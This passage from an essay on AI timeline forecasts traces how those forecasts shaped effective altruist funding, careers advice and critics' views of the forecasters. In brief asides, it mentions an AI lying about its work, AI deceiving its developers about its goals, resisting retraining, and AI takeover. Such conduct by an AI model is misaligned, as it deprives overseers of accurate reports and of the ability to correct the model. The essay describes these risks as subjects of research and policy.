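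This is reasonable for research on a specific failure, such as an AI that lies about its work, since developers can test whether a fix reduces it. It is less convincing for attempts to change the whole course of AI. People worried about superintelligence organised the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's founders approached one of their first investors. That may have been good or bad for safety, but nobody could have included such an effect in a cost-effectiveness calculation in 2010.

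### How the date changes the plan

Compound growth gives longtermists a reason to save their money. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. On a smaller scale, the £1,000 that Benjamin Franklin left to Boston in 1790 had grown to almost $5 million by 1990. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that governments could set up similar funds and spend the money whenever a good enough opportunity appeared.

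A nearby singularity reverses this advice. Suppose money can no longer influence the outcome once transformative AI arrives. A dollar invested at 5% becomes $1.63 after ten years. If there is a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives within those ten years, the expected value of waiting is $1.38, so saving is better. At 60%, it is $0.65, so spending now is better. The two options are equal at about 39%.

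People who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should spend quickly. Those who agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median dates for a broader milestone are around 2050, can keep more in reserve. Even people with short timelines have reason to hold some money back, because AI systems might soon do a year of safety work for the price of a few hours of a person's time, and a fund that had spent everything couldn't pay for that work.

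The forecast date also affects what to fund. A funder with twenty years to prepare can pay for doctorates, build an academic field and support treaty negotiations, but one with two years has to rely mainly on people who already have the skills, and on laws and company procedures that could take effect almost immediately. A short timeline does make technical work easier to plan in one respect, because the dangerous systems would probably resemble the ones researchers can study today. MacAskill notes that before deep learning succeeded, researchers knew much less about what useful safety work would look like.

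A funder unsure when advanced AI will arrive has reason to give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. Only the people working now can help if it arrives in 2028, whereas by 2050 many more people will probably have joined the field and can do much of the work that remains. The funder still has reason to support slower projects, because if it spends everything preparing for 2028 and the forecast is wrong, it will have little left to offer.

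### From extinction to power, lock-in and digital minds

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They reject the view, held for years by many people who expected superintelligence, that humanity would either fail to align AI with its goals and lose control forever, or succeed and use AI to solve every other problem.

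MacAskill and Moorhouse call these decisions and the developments behind them "grand challenges". They include an AI takeover, a takeover by the people who control the AI, new weapons of mass destruction, a race to claim resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the use of AI to distort or improve public understanding. For most of these, their argument requires only very fast progress, not unlimited growth, so many of the objections to a singularity don't apply to it.

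MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against concentrating on alignment and leaving the rest to a friendly superintelligence, because some challenges will arise before it exists and some opportunities to deal with them will close early. For example, a small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize power and would then decide what anyone could ask the superintelligence. Companies might also create millions of digital workers before any law settled whether those workers could suffer, and by then their owners would have a strong interest in the answer.

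Digital minds therefore play a larger part than they did in Bostrom's 2003 paper, where they mainly increased the number of good lives that the future could hold. Now they are also possible victims, who could have terrible lives in a civilisation that never goes extinct. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes AI rights, the governance of space, preventing autocracy and slowing the intelligence explosion among the ways to improve the long-term future.

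Research on population gives another reason not to prioritise preventing extinction automatically. In Tremlett's thread, Gustav Alexandrie summarises a chapter he wrote with Maya Eden about a disaster that kills 10% of people. If the population never recovers, 10% of all future lives are lost too, and preventing the disaster saves as many future lives per present life saved as preventing extinction does. Preventing extinction deserves priority only if the population would at least partly recover from smaller disasters, and most of the economic models they examine don't guarantee that it would.

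The wider agenda makes longtermism less dependent on one story about misaligned AI, but it also makes cluelessness worse. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about how to divide space or what rights a digital mind should have. A rule that seems fair in 2026 could be a serious mistake if it lasts for a million years. Keeping such decisions temporary is probably safer than trying to get them right the first time.

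### The case without longtermism

People can think AI risk is urgent without accepting the longtermist argument. Thorstad himself allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. If AI could kill everyone within ten years, most of its victims would be people who already exist.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of spending prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, that spending saves, on average, 8.3 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Each life costs about $120, so the money saves over thirty times as many lives as it would if spent on bednets. If the chance is only 0.1%, each life costs about $12,000, and bednets save three times as many lives for the same money. Longtermists can recommend the AI work in both cases, but someone who cares only about people alive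 today needs to believe that the risk is fairly high and fairly soon, because most of them will have died of other causes by 2100.

The two groups could still disagree sharply about whether to slow AI down. Around 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a one-year delay helps people alive today only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument and expects a future of a billion years would accept the same delay if it lowered the risk by more than one in a billion.

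## What the forecasts did to effective altruist funding and careers

When Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, hardly anyone was spending money to make AI safer. The Singularity Institute relied at first on money from its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins. Peter Thiel later became its best-known donor, and in 2006 he offered to match $100,000 in donations. In 2009 the institute's budget was still only about half a million dollars.

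The Singularity Institute's donors presumably thought a singularity was possible, but there is little sign that a particular forecast persuaded them to give. The Atkinses were enthusiasts from the start, and Karnofsky had the impression that Thiel disagreed with the institute's views. Expecting a singularity also didn't determine how the money should be spent. The institute first tried to hasten one, but soon began working to prevent a bad one.

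### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. One reason he gave was a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He considered that figure only moderately robust, but he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

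He also said that if the chance had been negligible, AI would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but the organisation would not have been "prioritizing it as highly" in 2016. That year, the higher priority mostly meant more of the senior staff's time, since he wasn't sure he would find any large grants to make.

The forecast date also affected whether Karnofsky thought the work could succeed. He had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but he doubted that anyone could do much about it so early, because he expected transformative AI to use methods so different from existing ones that earlier technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if the technology might be less than 20 years away. Conversations with researchers had separately convinced him that some problems were worth working on whatever the date.

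In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained where the 10% came from. He gave little weight to surveys because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers and close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were not a representative sample.

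The estimate that raised AI's priority thus came largely from a small circle of friends. It has still held up well. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate felt very bold in 2016, and they say some of the funder's early views now look accurate or even conservative, though transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. The grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). That October, the Singularity Institute's successor, MIRI, got an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy,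 *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

Open Philanthropy gave the possibility of early transformative AI as one reason for the size of its OpenAI grant. It expected AI risk to be a "disproportionately important" cause if transformative AI came early, meaning within 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks, and a board seat in 2017 would be worth much more than if the technology took a century.

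Open Philanthropy also made the grant to understand the field better and build relationships with leading researchers. It disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to two of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI did not depend on the grant, since its backers had committed $1 billion. Hoffman argued that OpenAI's real gain was the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

OpenAI did become extremely important, but it is much harder to say what the board seat changed. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said that Karnofsky had encouraged the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that any board member's influence is hard to establish. Another passage describes Altman as happy to have Open Philanthropy join and untroubled if it didn't. If that account is right, the grant did little to help OpenAI survive, which weakens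 both the complaint that the grant sped up AI and the claim that it bought much control.

### Paying people to challenge the forecasts

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that if their assumptions were wrong, "it would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars". They listed their probabilities and how far an argument would have to shift those probabilities to win $500,000.

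| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for an entry that moved either the 2043 figure or the catastrophe figure below 3% or above 75%. The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Strictly speaking, the probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund.

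Moving the fund's estimate for AGI by 2043 to either $500,000 threshold takes less evidence than the percentages suggest. Raising it from 20% to 45% takes evidence about three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and lowering it to 10% takes evidence a little over twice as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is. Yet the thresholds imply very different levels of danger. If the chance of catastrophe is the same for AGI that arrives before 2043, the fund's own estimates imply a 3% chance that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe. That chance would be 0.7% with both estimates at their lower thresholds and about 16% with both at their upper thresholds. The fund did not say how much money it would move in either case.

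FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. He suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked nearly the same questions in its own contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes. The judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same range as between the Future Fund's two thresholds. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 50%. An essay could therefore persuade one judge to adopt a colleague's view without much changing the organisation's overall position.

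The contest drew 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) named the winners of two first prizes of $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have less reason to save, so if markets expected transformative AI, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates than they were offering. Quintin Pope argued that the sudden rise of human abilities is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow whatever made it safe. The other winners included David Wheaton, who estimated a less than 1% chance that AI will by default deceive its developers about its goals, and Michael Cohen, who thought AI trained to imitate people probably didn't pose an existential risk.

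Several readers thought the essay on markets reached its conclusion too easily. A forecaster can accept that markets disagree and still think the markets are wrong. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and others found it obvious that investors weren't thinking about AGI at all. Matthew Barnett thought it useful to test even an obvious claim, but he doubted the essay's mechanism because investors excited about AI might save more and push interest rates down.

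The entries don't seem to have changed much. When asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy, Schukraft said he wouldn't describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that staff opinions varied, and that a contest seeking challenges would naturally reward people more sceptical than the judges. The announcement mentions no change to the grants.

Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. Berger and Oehlsen later described this as the contest's top prize, but it was a separate award. The tournament's superforecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, so Open Philanthropy was right not to defer to them on the pace of progress. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk remain untested.

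### From $168 million to over $1 billion

The large increases in spending came later. The table compares the main figures that Coefficient Giving and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, have published. The 2026 total comes from a *Semafor* interview.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
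| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |
| Charities that GiveWell recommends | $87 million | – | $175 million set aside |
| All causes | – | Over $1 billion | $2 billion expected |

The second row includes the technical research in the first row. Fieldbuilding means training people and setting up organisations to work on the problem. The AI figures are commitments, and some of the grants last two or three years, so the recipients' spending will rise more slowly than the figures in the table.

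AI's share of the total rises from about a third in 2025 to about half in 2026. Spending on everything else also grows, from roughly $650 million to roughly $1 billion. Global health therefore receives more money but a smaller share of the budget. GiveWell linked its growing needs to the 2025 cuts in government aid, which were unrelated to AI forecasts.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says one of its two main reasons for expanding this work is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says that people with short timelines are "looking increasingly correct". She cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI that writes code on its own, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI, none of which relies on a formal model like Cotra's. She also thinks most of the work would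 be worth doing even if the technology took much longer to arrive.

The second reason is money from new donors. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so a dollar given now can prepare them to use several more in two years. This argument would hold for a growing field even without short timelines, and Coefficient Giving also applies it to global health and farm animal welfare.

Urgency has led Coefficient Giving to approve grants faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

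Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods for aligning AI. That is nearly as much as the whole portfolio's total for 2024. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI's renewal is worth $68 million over three years, more than double its support in the previous four.

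Claire Zabel's team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. It is the most direct response to a forecast, since there would be no reason to have it if everyone expected the technology in 2060. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger said that Zabel was building the team and sorting through potentially useful projects.

### 80,000 Hours and career advice

*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) is an unusually clear example of a forecast changing a careers organisation's strategy. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it said its values hadn't changed. But it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago", and that there was only a limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed.

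The announcement affected some of the organization's services more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so their work changed less. Its writers and podcast producers had covered a wider range of subjects, and they would now need a strong reason to make anything that didn't help with AGI. The job board would still list other roles but be more selective about them. Old articles would stay online, though perhaps less prominently.

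80,000 Hours also planned to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and to do less to build up effective altruism in general. It would still cover biosecurity where AI made the danger worse. People interested in farm animal welfare could go to Animal Advocacy Careers, and those who were undecided could go to Probably Good. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the causes it left would become more neglected, and it didn't think that everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

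A reader called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours could promise in advance to return to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would identify signs that its strategy was failing. The reader's suggestion seems better, because staff hired for their knowledge of AGI will find it hard to decide later that AGI is no longer urgent.

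The best-documented effect on careers comes from an earlier investment that took longer to produce results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that grew into MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five people, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have done so anyway, since applicants are already interested in the field and only 4% to 7% are accepted. But a funder who in 2019 expected transformative AI by 2022 would have had little reason to pay for such a programme.

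### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI companies may soon provide most of the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the two companies' stock market listings will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners give away 10% a year, they will give $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

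Both inputs could easily be wrong. At a payout of 5% a year, the same assets would produce $18.5 billion, or about $9 billion if the shares also lost half their value. The estimate covers giving to every cause, and the individual donors may prefer universities or hospitals to AI safety. Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money, but Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come.

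A fund that spends 10% of its remaining money each year will have spent only 19% after two years, ignoring investment returns. Donors who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would therefore have to give much faster than the estimate assumes. Those who want to fund safety work also depend on the success of the companies whose technology worries them, because the shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly. They would have the least to give if progress stalled, when there would be less need for the money.

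### Were the forecasts really responsible?

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts had a large, bad effect on funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally had mistaken timelines and misjudged the odds of ruin, and that these beliefs determined where the money went. He posted the claim to invite corrections. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post remembered a private event in 2018 where two people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the part about danger. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that published forecasts may not fully record what advisers believed.

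In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the 2024 rate of spending on technical safety "too slow" and attributed it to trouble hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI made safety research more productive, because researchers could now study deception or resistance to retraining in real systems instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones.

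The dates partly support him. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, but technical safety research got only $46 million in 2024. A shorter timeline doesn't create good projects or people to assess them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. But Yudkowsky could reply that an organisation that expected AGI soon would have tried harder to hire in 2020, so the shortage of staff may be a result of the forecast.

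Donors' earlier interests explain their choice of AI as a cause better than they explain the recent growth in its funding. Karnofsky would have funded some AI work in 2016 even without his 10% forecast. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, also want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, which would increase spending on every cause. Neither fact explains why AI's share of the budget rose so quickly in 2025 and 2026.

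Progress in AI probably explains more of that rise than any forecasting model. It shortened timelines, but it also made safety research easier to test, brought more people into the field and raised the value of new donors' shares. It changed opinions too, including Berger's. He came from global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's March letter, he wrote that he had half expected progress to slow down for several years, but it had not. Even then, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend the year setting up new organisations. Within about six months, Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

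## Criticism of the forecasters' motives and beliefs

By September 2026, people who warned about superintelligence had become political targets. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe repeated attacks on effective altruism by Trump administration officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and a senior Pentagon official called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit the public's wider worries about AI. Academic critics had been making more detailed accusations for years.

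Critics accuse the forecasters of following a harmful ideology, holding a religious faith, and serving AI companies. The forecasts could still be right even if all of this is true. Motives affect a forecast's credibility only where others have to take the forecaster's word for part of it, such as a guessed probability or data that nobody else can see.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven ideologies that they regard as one overlapping bundle.

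| Letters | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to surpass their biological limits |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s |
| S | Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help it go well |
| C | Cosmism (modern) | Humans and their machines should spread through the universe |
| R | Rationalism | The LessWrong community's attempt to reason better |
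| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show where money and work do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

In *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think that movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

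As part of their evidence, Gebru and Torres cite the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Their argument also depends on a distinction between two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children, often by force. Second-wave eugenicists, among whom Gebru and Torres include transhumanists, would use genetic technology to select or alter people's traits, usually by individual choice.

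Critics also cite Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among them, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive before this mattered. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

The overlap between the groups is the best-supported part of the thesis, since several members of the Extropian list later shaped rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism. The link to eugenics is weaker. Huxley was both an early transhumanist and a eugenicist, but this doesn't show that donors to AI safety inherited his values. The category of second-wave eugenics is also very broad, and a superintelligent machine has nothing to do with human heredity. Gebru and Torres could answer that both projects involve ranking beings by intelligence and trying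 to make more of the highest-ranked. That describes some transhumanists fairly well, but not people who fund AI safety because they fear AI will kill their children.

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), the AI researcher Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes objected that an earlier version of the thesis treated people with very different politics as a single movement, much as a conspiracy theory does, and ignored transhumanism's left-wing traditions. In the 1920s, the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were already writing about redesigning human beings. Hughes has argued since the early 2000s that governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone.

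People in the bundle also attack one another. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote a manifesto for modern cosmism, calls effective altruists who fear AI an "organized ideological group" that manipulates the media. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, compares them to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard and accuses them of trying to keep AI away from ordinary Americans. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. His complaint is almost the reverse of Gebru and Torres's, since they think the ideology is driving the race to build AGI.

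Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, replies that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. That seems right, but people with common origins can still be opponents, as Catholics and Protestants were for centuries. A shared background helps explain why both sides expect AI to change everything, but not why the doomers want to stop it. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, and Yudkowsky would presumably welcome it if companies took that advice.

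Globaia, a science-communication group that made a guide to the thesis, adds that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. This makes the thesis more plausible, because a student can absorb a field's goals without knowing their history, but also harder to test, because even a researcher who has never heard of the Extropians can count as evidence of their influence.

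Even if the whole thesis were true, it wouldn't tell us when AGI will arrive. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to study racial bias in AI. The thesis matters in a more limited way, because if most of the forecasts come from one subculture, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the forecasters learned from one another. Karnofsky's 10% estimate in 2016, for example, relied heavily on three friends. Geoffrey Hinton and the thousands of researchers in AI Impacts' surveys provide a partial check, since most of them did not come from these groups.

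### Is effective altruism a vehicle for transhumanism?

Gleiberman makes a narrower claim, that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, newcomers hear about bednets and the distant poor, while more involved members are told that most of the people who need help haven't been born yet and that working on AI is the best way to help them. She thinks the movement's leaders used the cause of poverty to advance goals that transhumanists had held since the 1990s, including superintelligence, space settlement and digital minds.

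On this account, warnings about AI are a form of "inoculation", in which people admit a technology's flaws in advance to protect it from stronger criticism. Her best evidence is that longtermists have also described *not* building AGI as a disaster. She quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping out humanity. She also objects that calling superintelligence inevitable rules out banning it, the simplest way to avoid the danger.

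That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Soares and Yudkowsky have since campaigned for such a ban, which they would hardly do if they were only pretending to be afraid so that others would build AI. They may still hope that someone eventually builds a safe superintelligence, so Gleiberman could be right about their ultimate goal.

The charge that global health work is a disguise for a focus on AI is harder to believe. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives, which would be an extraordinary amount of work for a disguise. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That defence is weakening because AI is taking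 about half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget.

Hughes's 2002 advice to transhumanists doesn't settle the question either. Gleiberman reads it as rebranding, but Hughes and Sennesh present the same politics as a sincere left-wing tradition. Whether or not Hughes believed in the change, he could have pointed out that it would win supporters.

One version of the ideology charge comes from inside AI safety. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hinton signed. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The worry follows from Bostrom's arithmetic, in which digital minds make up nearly all of the possible future population. A utilitarian who cares only about total happiness could accept replacing humanity with enough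 happy machines. This is a reason to ask who controls the companies, but not to doubt that dangerous AI is coming. If Hendrycks is right, the danger is greater than the forecasts alone suggest.

### The comparison with religion

In *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, Johnson (2026) describes rationalists as an "eschatological movement", focused on the end of the present world and waiting for a "Machine God". Gleiberman likewise finds the transhumanist project full of apocalyptic symbolism. Kurzweil has done little to discourage the comparison. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

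The resemblance is much closer for Kurzweil than for the people behind *AI 2027*.

| Feature of prophecy | Kurzweil | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Salvation | People merge with machines and escape their biological limits | Superintelligence could bring great benefits, but could also kill everyone |
| A fixed date | 2029 and 2045, unchanged for two decades | Wide ranges, which the forecasters revise every few months |
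| Immortality | Nanobots and uploading could preserve people alive today | Plays no part in the argument for the date |

We can judge forecasters better by how they respond when a date passes than by how their beliefs sound. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil did something a little like this when he counted phones in pockets as fulfilling his prediction of computers embedded in clothing. Lifland and Kokotajlo responded as forecasters should, though they could still be badly wrong. They judged that *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred, moved their dates later, and then moved them earlier when new data came in.

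In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker describes an ideology of technological salvation that turns every problem into a technical one, promises endless growth, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. He thinks it appeals to technology billionaires because it gives a moral purpose to what already makes them rich.

Becker also argues on scientific grounds that exponential trends come to an end, that Mars is a terrible place to live, and that brains are not enough like computers for uploading to be a safe bet. These objections bear on whether the forecasts are true, whatever the forecasters' motives. They are most damaging to Kurzweil, whose claims about the 2040s depend on decades of accelerating growth. A forecast that AI will make research ten times faster for a few years doesn't depend on uploading, living on Mars or endless exponential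 growth.

A forecast that resembles religion can still be true, just as nuclear missiles are real even though the Book of Revelation describes fire falling from heaven. But the resemblance makes the fact that many clever people believe in a singularity weaker evidence for one, because stories of doom and salvation have always attracted followers. Suppose a community of believers would have an 80% chance of forming if superintelligence were near, and a 40% chance if it were not. Discovering such a community should then only double the odds that superintelligence is near. Test scores and measurements of research speed don't have this weakness, since they don't depend on what anyone hopes for.

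A related argument is that every previous prediction of the end of the world has failed. This record is weaker evidence against forecasts of human extinction than against forecasts of a transformed world, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The world has been transformed at least twice, by farming and by industry, but there is no sign that prophets predicted either change.

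### Views of history

Fisher and Severini also use the word "faith", but they aim it mainly at people who, like Kurzweil, are certain that AI will transform society. They call believers in transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and argue that the two camps disagree less about computers than about history, on three questions:

- Can something that isn't biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
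- How far back should we look for trends, and how far ahead can we extend them?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold back progress, keep level with them, or fall behind?

Fisher and Severini don't think technical expertise can settle these questions, so they want philosophers and historians to take part in the debate. They apply the same standard to sceptics. Modis, for instance, assumes that all growth follows an S-curve, and they think this takes for granted what he needs to explain.

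They also doubt that surveys of experts avoid the problem. Bostrom relied on such surveys in *Superintelligence*. According to Fisher and Severini, only 31% of the people approached for one of them answered, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences its creators had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts' later surveys drew on a much wider group, but they also included only people willing to answer.

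The argument explains the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis very well, but it fits the forecasts of 2026 less well because researchers have turned parts of these questions into measurements. The question of whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks is close to the comparison of a and b in the research-feedback equation, which researchers can at least estimate. The AI Futures Project also avoids the first question by defining its milestones in terms of what a company would choose. A company can prefer AI researchers to human ones without deciding whether they are truly intelligent. But the answer to whether AI could keep a civilisation stable for a million years still depends mostly on how people view history.

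Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who believe this have a strong incentive to build it first. Publishing a predicted date may therefore speed up the race. A forecast can also have the opposite effect, and the AI Futures Project hopes that its own will persuade companies to pause.

### Does talk of superintelligence serve AI companies?

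Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They argue that superintelligence is a convenient risk for companies to discuss because it threatens profits only if AI escapes control, and profits would no longer matter then. By contrast, rules about discrimination, working conditions or data centres' water use would cost companies money now.

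Others think the companies want more regulation. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of warning about AI so that governments will protect them from smaller rivals. Andreessen has his own interest in the matter because he invests in AI companies. Different companies could have different motives, but an explanation is weak if it works equally well whether a company seeks regulation or avoids it.

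Some people have also given warnings that were against their financial interest. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over fears of human extinction. In the version Goertzel retells, Coxon left two months before his shares vested. Goertzel objects that Coxon already belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined the company. That makes his resignation weaker evidence about what he saw there, but it doesn't suggest that he was motivated by money. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares.

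The calls for a slowdown that AI chief executives made that September are more ambiguous. A slowdown would mean giving up some growth, but it could also preserve the leading companies' advantage.

Financial interests matter when judging the newest forecasts, because so much of their evidence comes from Anthropic. Its employees estimated how much faster AI made them, while many owned shares whose price would depend on the answer. Anthropic could also remove unpublished material from METR's report, which appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and METR's staff saw the evidence that readers couldn't. But a forecast that relies on this data deserves less confidence than one based on tests that outsiders can repeat.

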